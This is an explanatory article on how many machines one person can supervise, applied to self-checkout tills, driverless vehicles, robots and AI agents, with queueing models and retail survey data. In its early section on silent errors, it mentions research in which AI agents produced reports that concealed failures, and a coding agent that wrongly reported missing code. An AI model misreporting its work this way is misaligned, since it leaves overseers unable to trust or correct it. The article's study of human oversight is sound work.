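# How many machines can one person supervise? Evidence from deployed automation and what it implies for AI agents

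## What is a supervision ratio?

A supervision ratio is the number of machines an employer assigns to each person on duty. It is usually written 1:N, so 1:20 means one person and twenty machines. When supermarkets with self-checkout tills, warehouses with robots and companies with driverless cars draw up staff rotas, they must decide how many machines one person can look after before mistakes go unnoticed or machines stand idle waiting for help. Management theory has an older, similar term, *span of control*, for the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses "span of supervision" for the military version.

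Firms that run AI agents now face the same question. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company database. Asked for a Friday train ticket, a simple chatbot explains how to buy one, while an agent opens the booking site, compares the trains, fills in the form and pays. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from ordinary software by saying that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent works out its steps while it runs, so nobody can inspect them all beforehand, and somebody has to check them during or after the work. Foster thinks a person may be able to check one agent's steps in detail but cannot do so for hundreds of agents.

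Microsoft, which sells AI agents, tells business leaders to find "the optimal ratio of humans to agents" for each task, and expects everyone from interns to executives to become an "agent boss". No one has given them a number, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many agents an expert can reliably oversee, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, as an open question. People remain the main check on agents already in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% rely primarily on human evaluation and 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

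### The basic terms

An *exception* is an event in which a machine needs a person's decision or help before it can go on. For example, when a customer scans a bottle of wine at a self-checkout till, the till locks until an attendant confirms the customer's age. The *exception rate* is the number of exceptions per machine per hour, per mile or per task. The unit matters because a till that locks once in every twenty baskets might lock once an hour on a busy Saturday but only once in an entire quiet morning.

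*Handling time* is the time a person spends on one exception, including the time needed to understand the situation. The attendant spends nearly all of it walking over, reading the screen and looking at the customer's identity card, and only a second tapping the button. When an AI agent stops halfway through a long task, the person may have to read through everything it has done before giving a one-word answer.

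*Utilisation* is the share of a supervisor's working time that goes on handling exceptions and reviewing work. An attendant who spends 45 minutes of an hour unlocking tills is at 75%. The remaining fifteen minutes are not pure slack, since two tills sometimes lock at once. (Exception rate and handling time are also the raw material for calculating how many machines one person can serve.)

A *silent error* is a mistake that the machine does not report and that triggers no alarm, such as a till charging a customer last week's price for coffee. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a visible error and a silent one from a recorded session of a coding agent, which writes and edits software. The agent tried to read a file through the wrong path, although an earlier search had located it, and the read visibly failed. Later it reported that a piece of login setup was missing,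 although the code it had inspected contained that setup. A supervisor who waited for visible failures would notice only the first error.

The exception rate does not include silent errors, so a low rate may mean that the machine seldom goes wrong or that it goes wrong without stopping. The rate is even harder to interpret for AI agents, because the supervisor often relies on the agent's own account of its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents produced reports that concealed failures.

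### Three kinds of supervision

In *help on request*, the person acts only when a machine sends a request. In *continuous monitoring*, the person watches the machines as they work and must notice problems unprompted. In *review*, the person checks proposed actions or finished work.

Suppose Dana, a clerk in an accounts office, supervises twenty AI agents that pay suppliers' invoices. The ratio is 1:20 whichever kind of supervision the office chooses. One agent is about to pay the same bill twice because the supplier sent it by email and again by post, with the invoice number in a different format.

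Under help on request, each agent stops about once every two hours because it cannot match an invoice to an order, and Dana takes three minutes to resolve the problem. Twenty agents produce ten requests an hour, which leaves half of Dana's time free, so the office could plausibly give her more agents. Dana never sees the double payment because nothing made the agent stop.

Under continuous monitoring, Dana watches twenty live screens and has no queue. If she divides her attention evenly, she watches each agent for three minutes an hour, and it works unwatched for the other fifty-seven. She catches the double payment if she happens to be looking at the right screen when it happens and remembers the earlier bill. This assumes her attention stays steady, but people are poorly suited to long spells of passive watching.

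Under review, no payment leaves the office until Dana approves it. Each agent prepares six an hour, so 120 reach her every hour and each gets thirty seconds. She sees the double payment and will catch it if the screen also lists what the office has already paid. If a software update doubles the agents' speed, each payment gets fifteen seconds, but the ratio is still 1:20. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that if every action gets the same depth of review, the burden grows in proportion to the number of actions. Under review, then, the number of agents is a poor measure of Dana's work, and payments per hour would be a better one.

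*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *handover*, where a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, from *error detection*, where the person has to identify bad behaviour and decide whether to override it. Help on request provides handover but very little error detection. Letting one person supervise many machines this way therefore relies partly on each machine's ability to recognise when it is in trouble.

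Published descriptions often blur the kinds of supervision. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles to ask how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists provide support when a truck requests it. Waymo contrasted its agents (here meaning people) with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration. A Waymo agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and returns to a general pool. Zoox's reply is harder to classify because it describes a team that "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" but whose members are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Tesla's operators monitor the queue of help requests. Axios, in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), called such workers "human overseers", which may suggest people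 watching cars on screens, but most of these companies describe something different.

A person supervising AI agents may switch between all three kinds within an hour. Anthropic says that users who approve an agent's actions one at a time sometimes tune out the repeated prompts. Its coding agent, Claude Code, also has a mode that lets the user review the whole plan before it acts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users tend to let the agent run and interrupt when something looks odd, and that the agent pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. The mix is largely a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from capability. A very capable agent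 has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Two firms could therefore run the same agent at the same ratio but require very different work from their supervisors.

### How a published ratio misleads

Suppose the kind of supervision is clear. The two numbers in the ratio can still be the wrong ones.

A supervision ratio can count either all the staff a firm employs or only those on duty. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) distinguished the two in its February letter, which complained that many manufacturers had disclosed neither how many remote operators they employ nor how many vehicles a single operator is responsible for at any given time. The two counts differ greatly for any service that runs around the clock. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. They average 42 of the week's 168 hours, so keeping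 one position staffed at all times takes four employees, before holidays and sick leave. A firm on this pattern with one person on shift for every 20 vehicles (1:20) has one employee for every five (1:5), and could publish either ratio. Breaks also affect the number of vehicles per person on duty. May Mobility gives its remote staff 80 minutes of breaks in a working day of eight and a quarter hours, and during those minutes either a colleague covers or that number rises.

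A fleet is larger than the number of vehicles working at any moment, because some are charging, waiting for repairs or parked in depots. Waymo's letter gives the size of its fleet and the number of human agents on duty, but withholds "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential. Dividing the two published numbers would count parked cars as supervised ones. It would also suggest that each agent has a separate set of cars, when the agents share one pool. AI agents are hard to count for a different reason, which is that an agent can start further agents to do parts of its task. If a person has five agents and each runs four helpers, the ratio is 1:5 or 1:25 depending on whether the helpers are counted.

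A supervision ratio also depends on what other duties the supervisors have and whether the people who help them are counted. Waymo (2026) includes in its on-duty count an Event Response Team that coordinates with emergency services and manages the aftermath of collisions. A team member on the phone to the police can't also advise a car stuck behind a delivery van, so including the team can make the number of cars per supervisor look too low. Leaving out helpers can make it look too high. Motional, for example, may send field staff to a vehicle that its remote agents cannot get moving. Similarly, if Dana can pass every difficult invoice to a senior accountant, her handling time falls and the office can report a better ratio without counting the accountant's hours. People who oversee AI agents usually have other duties too, since, as Mitchell and colleagues stress, they are typically also the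 agents' users and are trying to get a job done with them.

A ratio may also change over time. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time, and will withdraw robotaxis from service, bring in more people or move work to another centre if needed. A single published figure could be a day's average, the ratio in its best hour or an upper limit.

The most serious omission is the exception rate, or how often the machines need help. Supervising twenty machines that each need help once a day is a different job from supervising twenty that each need it every ten minutes. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on their replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. May Mobility argued that such numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading" because the industry has no standard way of counting.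 That argument is convenient for the company, but it has some merit. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person has answered. Strictly, those are not exceptions, since the car could go on without help. One company might count every request and another only the answered ones, which would give very different rates for the same car.

### What meaningful oversight requires

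Even an accurate ratio only counts people, and having a person present does not make oversight reliable. Lawyers and researchers call oversight "meaningful" or "effective" when it reduces risk. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: the person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. This means the supervisor must be able to notice a problem, understand it, and intervene in time.

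Whether an overseer notices a problem depends on the equipment as much as on the person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer detects it. If Dana's screen displays only the invoice in front of her, she cannot see the double payment, however careful she is. Even if the information is there, she may miss it if the job is dull enough. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help losing focus. They count this as a loss of self-control, though the job is at fault.

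Supervision also requires understanding. In an experiment with 36 people overseeing a coding agent, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that some participants tested the code and looked at its results, yet never tried the particular check that could have revealed a silent defect. They were confident, and by most outward signs they were supervising.

To act, a supervisor needs controls that work and enough time to use them, so a disconnected stop button or an override available for only a split second is not enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a supervisor of agents be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken final effect. Supervisors who have the formal authority to intervene may still not use it. Sterz and colleagues observe that people who must file a report after every override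 may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify the intervention.

The definitions differ on how quickly the person must act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) ties meaningful oversight to monitoring in real time and overriding where necessary, and warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not always work on agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. Sterz and colleagues also accept reversing a faulty decision later. This wider definition seems more useful for setting ratios. If the bank can recall Dana's payments until midnight, an afternoon review is in time. If the money is gone within a second, the check has to come before payment, and one person can supervise far fewer agents. Greater autonomy makes this harder because it can shorten the time available to intervene while increasing how much each operator has to cover, as *Testing and Evaluation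 of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns.

An employer can test whether these conditions hold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known-bad outputs to the work awaiting approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, based on how risky the work is and the length of the period. In Dana's office, that would mean adding a few duplicate payments to the pile awaiting approval and limiting how many payments each reviewer handles per hour, with a lower limit for large sums.

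## How is the number of machines per person calculated?

Whether Dana could look after more than twenty agents depends mainly on how long each agent runs before it stops and how long she needs to get it going again. Robotics researchers combine these two times into an estimate called *fan-out*, the most machines one person can keep working. Factory engineers studied the same problem decades earlier using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, which also gives the time machines spend waiting for help.

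Suppose each machine runs for 60 minutes between exceptions, on average, and each exception takes a person 2 minutes.

### Fan-out

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines *neglect time* as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold, and *interaction time* as how long the person must then spend with it to restore its performance. In the example, neglect time is 60 minutes and interaction time is 2 minutes. While one machine runs unattended, the person can visit 30 others for 2 minutes each, which makes 31 machines in total.

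$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1 = \frac{60}{2} + 1 = 31$$

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same figure from the share of the person's time that each machine takes. One machine takes 2 minutes in every 62, or 3.2%, which gives 62 ÷ 2 = 31 machines per person.

Fan-out assumes that the machines stop on a perfect schedule. The first machine stops at 9:00, the second at 9:02, and so on until the thirty-first stops at 10:00. The person finishes with that one at 10:02, just as the first machine stops again, so the person works without a break and no machine has to wait. If there were a thirty-second machine, or if any machine stopped a minute early, a machine would have to wait.

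Some versions of the formula leave out the "plus one", which can cause confusion. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide *activity time*, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, by interaction time. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so its activity time includes the interaction. A locked till does nothing while the attendant deals with it, so its activity time is only the 60 minutes and the answer is 30. Adding one gives 31 for the same situation, because it counts the till being helped as well as the 30 that are running.

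Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put a simulated robot in a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than those they saw when people were in charge. People redirected a robot as soon as they saw it heading for a dead end, and they gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with long ones. An employer who times a machine running alone in a trial could overestimate fan-out in the same way.

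Fan-out depends on the task and the display as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood held races in which eight people each used 18 simulated robots to search a maze, and counted how many robots were active on average. The average was 1.46 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 with robots that planned a path around them. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the path-planning robots reached 9.09. In the original maze, but with a smaller display that forced people to scroll, they fell to 3.97. The last three figures come from the same type of robot, so you can't reliably use a fan-out measured in one workplace to predict fan-out in another with harder work or worse screens.

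A firm can even raise its fan-out by making its machines worse. In another race, an average of 1.62 bouncing robots were active at the fastest speed and 4.44 at the slowest, because a slow robot takes longer to run into something. Accepting poorer work has a similar effect. Crandall and colleagues explain that neglect time depends on the performance threshold, so a person who sets a lower threshold can leave each robot alone for longer.

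The simple formula also applies only if the robots are identical and one robot's performance does not affect another's. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the person to attend to the others. One robot that needs attention every few minutes can make the whole team fail this test, even if the others can run unattended for hours.

### Adding the time machines spend waiting

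Real machines do not stop on a timetable. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising simulated military drones, add waiting time to the bottom of the formula:

$$\text{corrected fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs help. If these two kinds of waiting together average 2 minutes per exception, the example becomes 60/(2 + 2) + 1, or 16, which is just over half the earlier answer.

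After turning to the machine, the person needs further time to work out what it was doing and what went wrong. Cummings and Mitchell call this *cognitive reorientation* and count it as part of interaction time. Handling time also includes it. Their software tracked cursor movements, which showed when someone had selected a drone but not when that person had understood its problem.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four drones for two half-hour sessions. Each person used one of four versions of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Waits in the queue for the person's attention averaged 35 seconds. Waits that occurred because the person was doing nothing else but hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds. These failures to notice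 accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

Including waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, which should have left people with plenty of time. The version that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them did badly because participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that these percentages are rough, since only three people used each version. In the example, they would lower the estimate from 31 to somewhere between 10 and 20.

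The corrected formula counts some of the person's time twice. When machine B waits because the person is helping machine A, the formula adds those minutes to B's time, although it has already counted them in A's. The formula also needs the waiting time as an input, but that depends on the number of machines, which the formula is supposed to find. It works better as a warning that fan-out is too optimistic than as a way to choose a ratio. To choose a ratio, it helps to calculate the queue directly.

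### The machine-repair model

In textile mills and machine shops, one worker would tend a row of automatic machines that occasionally stopped. If two stopped together, one had to wait for the worker, and engineers called the lost production *machine interference*. *The Economic Assignment of Men to Machines* (Nagachandran, 1976) reviews the early solutions, including those by Palm and Ashcroft. Some of the mathematics came from telephone exchanges, where a call had to wait if another was already using the line. *A survey of the machine interference problem* (Haque and Armstrong, 2007) covers later research and describes a trend towards models with random rather than fixed timings.

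Palm's model assumes that all the machines stop equally often and all the workers are equally skilled. Running times and handling times vary randomly, each following an exponential distribution. A machine that has run for an hour is therefore no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just restarted. Many stoppages take less time than average to handle, and a few take much longer. The model also assumes that one machine's stoppages don't affect another's and that the system has been running long enough to settle into a steady pattern.

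At any moment, each machine is running, waiting for help or getting it. The same was true of the laboratory robots in *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023). They did the easy parts of a task themselves and joined a queue when they needed a person to steer them through a delicate part, such as inserting an object into a hole. Fifteen people recorded 431 successful demonstrations of a coffee-making task this way, compared with 168 in the same time when each person had to steer one robot through the whole task.

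Over a long period, the number of running machines must rise from 19 to 20 as often as it falls from 20 to 19. With 19 running, the number rises when the person finishes an exception, which takes 2 minutes on average. With 20 running, it falls when any one of them stops, which happens on average every 60/20 = 3 minutes. The system must therefore spend 1.5 times as long with 20 machines running as with 19. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of neighbouring numbers, and together these ratios give the share of time spent with each number of machines running.

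The person is idle only when all N machines are running. If r is the average running time divided by the average handling time (here 60/2 = 30), the share of time the person is busy is

$$\text{utilisation} = 1 - \frac{r^N/N!}{1 + r + r^2/2! + \dots + r^N/N!}$$

where N! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to N. The lecture notes *Machine-repairmen problem* give the same formula in different symbols. For 20 machines, the top of the fraction is about 143 billion and the bottom about 377 billion. All the machines are running 38% of the time, and the person is busy for the other 62%.

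The average wait for help is 2.5 minutes. A person who is busy 62% of the time works for 37.2 minutes of each hour, which is enough to handle 18.6 exceptions at 2 minutes each. Twenty machines share those exceptions, so each machine has one every 64.5 minutes on average. It runs for 60 of those minutes, gets help for 2, and waits for the other 2.5.

With 31 machines, the person is idle for 751 billion / 6,611 billion, or 11.4%, of the time and busy for the other 88.6%. They handle 26.6 exceptions an hour, so each machine has one every 69.9 minutes on average. Subtracting the 60 minutes the machine runs and the 2 minutes the exception takes to handle leaves an average wait of 7.9 minutes, about four times the handling time.

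| Machines per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Machines running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.8 minutes | 9.6 |
| 20 | 62% | 2.5 minutes | 18.6 |
| 25 | 75% | 4.3 minutes | 22.6 |
| 31 | 89% | 7.9 minutes | 26.6 |
| 40 | 99% | 19.2 minutes | 29.6 |

One person can keep at most 30 of these machines running, because 30 running machines produce an exception every 2 minutes and handling those exceptions takes all of the person's time. The fan-out formula predicts that 31 machines are enough to keep 30 running. The queueing model predicts an average of only 26.6, because stoppages are random, so sometimes the person has nothing to do and at other times several machines are waiting. Going from 31 machines to 40 adds only three running machines and more than doubles the wait.

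Waits also vary around the average. At 1:20, the person can help immediately with about four in ten exceptions, while the rest wait more than 4 minutes on average.

To choose a row from the table, an employer needs a further criterion, such as a limit on utilisation or the lowest cost. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance dropped significantly above 70% utilisation, and that limit allows 22 machines in this example. Factories instead weighed the worker's pay against the cost of idle machines. If the worker costs £30 an hour and each machine costs £5 an hour, an hour of machine running time is cheapest when the worker has about 26 machines. If each machine costs £30 an hour, the cheapest number is 17, because idle machines are more expensive. This calculation counts only the production lost while a machine waits, so it suits a loom better than a robot stopped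 on a level crossing, where waiting could be dangerous.

### Fewer exceptions or faster handling

Suppose an improvement halves the exception rate, so that each machine runs for 120 minutes between exceptions. Fan-out rises from 31 to 61. If the employer keeps one person for every 20 machines, the person's utilisation falls from 62% to 33%, and the average wait falls from 2.5 minutes to 52 seconds.

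Halving the handling time to 1 minute also raises fan-out to 61 and lowers utilisation to 33%, but the average wait falls to 26 seconds. About 19.5 of the 20 machines run on average in both cases, but faster handling leaves twice as many stoppages, each half as long. An employer who cares only about output can choose the cheaper improvement, but one whose machines are dangerous while stopped has reason to care about how long each stoppage lasts.

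Handling time can be the easier of the two to change, since a better screen may shorten it without any change to the machine. *Seven principles of efficient human robot interaction* (Goodrich and Olsen, 2003) mostly emphasizes efficient interfaces. Olsen and Goodrich warn that greater autonomy can be counterproductive if it makes the machine harder to instruct. They imagine a robot that takes orders written in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders would take so long that the person gained nothing. In the earlier example, if running time doubles to 120 minutes and handling time doubles to 4, fan-out is still 31. With 20 machines per person, the person is still busy 62% of the time, but the average wait doubles to 5 minutes. Handling time could easily grow this way with AI agents, because an agent that works alone for longer leaves more for the person to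 read when it stops.

Waits are also shorter when handling times are more predictable. Nagachandran reproduces a formula by Ashcroft for exceptions that all take exactly the same time. If every exception took exactly 2 minutes, the average wait at 1:20 would fall from 2.5 minutes to 1.4, while the number of running machines would rise only from 18.6 to 18.9. In Nagachandran's own simulations, the pattern of handling times likewise made no significant difference to how much the machines were used. A factory manager could reasonably ignore the pattern, but it matters to anyone who has promised customers a quick response. A job with mostly 30-second exceptions and an occasional half-hour one will produce longer waits than a job with the same average but more even handling times.

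### Sharing machines among several people

Suppose a firm has ten people supervising 200 of these machines. The ratio is 1:20 whether each person has their own 20 machines or all the exceptions go into one queue and whoever is free takes the next one.

The average wait is 2.5 minutes with separate posts, as before, and about 4 seconds with a shared queue. With separate posts, a machine waits whenever its own supervisor is busy, which is 62% of the time, even if the other nine supervisors are free. A machine in a shared queue waits only when all ten are busy, which is about 14% of the time. Even then, someone becomes free every 12 seconds on average, because each of the ten takes 2 minutes per exception.

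*Machine-repairmen problem* gives an example with much busier staff, in which ten repairers look after 60 machines that need a great deal of repair. When each repairer looks after six machines alone, they keep the equivalent of 35.3 machines running. Working in pairs raises this to 37.4, two teams of five reach 39.1, and a single pool reaches 39.7. Pairing brings almost half the benefit of a single pool, which is useful where a large pool would mean long walks across a factory floor.

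Pooling shortens the queue without reducing the work. In the 200-machine example, each person is busy 64% of the time, slightly more than before, because machines that wait less run more and so stop more often. People in a pool may also know each machine less well. If that adds 30 seconds to the handling of each exception, the average wait rises to 24 seconds and a machine is out of action for 2.9 minutes per exception, still much less than the 4.5 minutes with separate posts. But the staff are then busy 80% of the time, well above the 70% at which Cummings and Mitchell report that performance suffers, and a manager who looked only at waiting times would miss this.

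It may be worth leaving some of the capacity of a pool of operators unused. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment with a simulation of several people supervising independent robots, and found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

### What the calculations omit

The machine-repair model, like the exception rate, leaves out silent errors. If a software update made machines less likely to request help, fan-out might rise from 31 to 61 even if they were making more mistakes. Cummings and Mitchell's correction covers problems that the person notices late, but not errors that nobody notices.

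Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, simulated a choice of this kind. Their robot boats, which monitored water quality, learned when to join the queue for a human operator and when to carry on alone. This cut the boats' idle time by up to 68% compared with a queue that every boat joined. A boat that carried on had a 20% chance of failure if it was about to lose its connection and a 90% chance if its battery was low. Raeissi and Farinelli assumed that a boat could always detect its own problems, which they acknowledge may be a significant challenge in some settings.

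False alarms cause the opposite error. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise the standard measure for ignoring them. If every real exception in the example came with one false alarm that also took 2 minutes to check, each machine would interrupt the person every 30 minutes and fan-out would drop to 16.

The models also leave out fatigue. In them, an exception takes an average of 2 minutes in both the first and eighth hours of a shift, and the person works equally well at 20% and 90% utilisation. People lose track of a situation when they are overloaded and, as Cummings and Mitchell note, when they are bored. Low utilisation therefore leaves the person time to spare but doesn't guarantee that they are alert enough to use it well.

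Finally, both Palm's model and the pooling calculation assume that machines stop independently. If a power cut stops all twenty machines at a 1:20 post, the operator needs about 40 minutes to restart them all. Ten people sharing 200 stopped machines would need about as long, because none of them would be free to help another.

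## How many self-checkout stations can one attendant watch?

A self-checkout attendant has two jobs. The first is to help customers whose station has stopped and called for help, perhaps because they are buying wine or because the scale in the bagging area has registered something the scanner didn't. This is help on request. The second is to notice customers who skip an item, weigh grapes as carrots or leave without paying. This is mostly continuous monitoring, because a missed scan that the scale doesn't catch is a silent error that somebody has to see happen.

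ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022) describes these as the reactive and proactive sides of the role. In its survey of 6,170 attendants at nine large retailers in the United States, Britain, mainland Europe and Australia, 55% said helping shoppers mattered most, 27% said responding to alerts and only 18% said preventing abuse. The two jobs also interfere with each other, and one attendant worried that whenever the attendant turned to help someone, other customers might be bagging unscanned goods. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2024) reports similar accounts from 22 current and former US cashiers, who described handling several customers' demands at once while policing them.

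The machine-repair model from the previous section shows why the two jobs lead to different ratios. Suppose each station is in constant use and runs for an average of 10 minutes between exceptions, and each exception takes the attendant 30 seconds, including the walk. The last column shows the attendant's remaining time divided equally among the stations.

| Stations per attendant | Share of time spent helping | Average wait for help | Time left to watch each station, per hour |
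|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 28% | 9 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 12 | 55% | 27 seconds | 2 minutes |

A ratio of 1:12 looks reasonable if the attendant only has to help customers. They wait less than half a minute on average, and the attendant is well below the 70% utilisation at which performance tends to suffer. But adding stations sharply reduces the time available to watch each one. Going from three stations to six cuts it by more than half, because the attendant is interrupted more often and has more customers to watch. The last column underestimates watching time per station if the attendant can see several stations at once, and overestimates it if their attention drifts, as people's does when they wait for rare events.

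### Staffing before the laws

In the ECR survey, 59% of attendants usually worked alone. Of these, 28% looked after one to four stations, 34% five or six, 22% seven or eight, and 16% nine or more. A political director in California for the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the main US grocery union, complained in LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out* that workers there oversaw as many as five or six stations, an ordinary workload by the survey's figures. According to Voice of OC, the president of the same local branch later told the Santa Ana city council that workers had to monitor 8, 10 or even 12 stations, though 12 would have been unusual in the survey.

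Just 37% of attendants felt able to monitor all their stations, while 38% said they could do so only when it was quiet and 25% said they could not do so at all. The share who felt able to fell from 47% among those with one to four stations to 26% among those with nine or more, a smaller drop than one might expect when the number of machines at least doubles. Even with four or fewer stations, most attendants struggled at least some of the time.

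Training made a similar difference. Of the attendants who had received any training, 42% felt able to cope, compared with 24% of those who had received none. Among those with a day or more of training, it was 53%. Experience may explain part of this gap, since people who worked on self-checkout only at busy times were less likely to have been trained. The figures can't be taken to describe the industry as a whole, because the nine retailers volunteered for the survey and one of them supplied 3,072 of the responses, about half.

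Some attendants have a third job, which is reviewing purchases made through "scan and go" systems. Customers scan goods as they shop, and the software selects some customers for a partial check at the exit. An attendant might rescan five items from a basket of thirty. If the customer failed to scan one item, five random picks have only about a one-in-six chance of including it. A check also takes far longer than approving a bottle of wine, so customers at the fixed stations have to wait, or the attendant rushes the check. ECR Retail Loss suggests separate staff for the two systems. A ratio that counts only fixed stations leaves out this work.

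### How often customers need help

The survey recorded alerts per hour, not per transaction. Age checks came up "many times an hour" for 62% of attendants, security tag removals for 59%, and weight alerts for 56%. More than half also dealt at least hourly with barcodes that wouldn't scan, customers who couldn't find loose items in the menu, and contactless payment problems.

These answers are too vague to calculate the exception rate that the formulas need. "Many times an hour" might mean five or fifty, and the alerts might come from four stations or twelve. ECR Retail Loss urges retailers to start measuring how often each type of alert occurs and how long customers wait, which suggests that many were setting staffing levels without knowing either.

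There are better figures for the errors that nobody reports. In a 2026 study, also for ECR Retail Loss, the University of Leicester criminologist Matt Hopkins looked at 39 retailers in Europe, North America, Australia and the Middle East. According to the university, customers missed a scan in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, at an average cost of €2.50 each time. They picked the wrong item from the menu in about 0.2%, which cost €1.50. Walkaways, where the customer pays for nothing, were much rarer but cost €88 each.

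At those rates, catching missed scans is seldom worth an extra wage. Suppose six stations each serve 20 customers an hour. Customers will miss one to six scans an hour, costing the store €3 to €14. A second attendant would change the ratio from 1:6 to 1:3 and might cost €20 an hour, so the store would lose money even if that person prevented every missed scan. But preventing one walkaway about every four hours would cover the wage. The financial case for a second attendant therefore depends heavily on preventing rare, expensive thefts, or on benefits such as shorter waits that don't appear in the loss figures.

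### How much loss self-checkout causes

*Shrinkage* is the difference between the stock a shop should have, according to its purchase and sales records, and the stock it counts. It includes shoplifting from the shelves, theft by staff and paperwork errors as well as missed scans, so researchers have to estimate how much of it comes from self-checkout. They have done this in three ways.

The simplest way to estimate how much loss self-checkout causes is to ask retailers. Beck (2022), in *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail*, surveyed 93 retailers in 25 countries, mostly through their loss-prevention staff. On average, they attributed 20% of their unexplained losses to self-checkout. The average was 23% among the third who said they had done research to check. Beck, who also ran the attendants' survey, says these figures are perceptions, not hard evidence.

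Another method is to examine the transactions themselves. ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkout* describes monitoring and video analysis of €72 billion of transactions. Unscanned goods came to 0.44% of self-checkout sales and 9.5% of all recorded store shrinkage. This is less than half of what the loss-prevention staff estimated, but it leaves out walkaways and misidentified items, so the two figures needn't conflict.

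Researchers can also compare whole stores. In Hopkins's study, shrinkage rose by an average of 22% in the first year after stores introduced self-checkout. According to Retail Customer Experience, it was also 33% higher than in comparable stores without the machines, and the effect varied widely with the retailer, the type of store and its customers. These comparisons include every kind of loss, but they also pick up the effects of anything else that differed between the stores or changed in the same year. According to Convenience Store, the same study found that total losses are no higher today than in 2018, although self-checkout has spread since then. Retailers may have learned to control losses from self-checkout, or other kinds of loss may have fallen.

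None of these methods shows how much of the loss is theft, although The Grocer described the 22% rise as loss "through theft". The retailers in the study put theft's share of self-checkout losses anywhere from 6% to 80%, and attendants in the 2022 survey guessed 51% on average. The share matters for staffing because an honest customer who missed a barcode needs only a reminder. When a screen prompted customers to check or rescan an item, more than 80% corrected the mistake themselves.

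### The laws

A 2024 California bill, SB 1446, would have required one employee for every two self-checkout stations, but it died in the state Assembly. In April 2025 the city council of Long Beach, California, took up a proposal with the same ratio. The city manager's response, *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025), listed several options, including a milder law with "three or four" stations per employee or no ratio at all.

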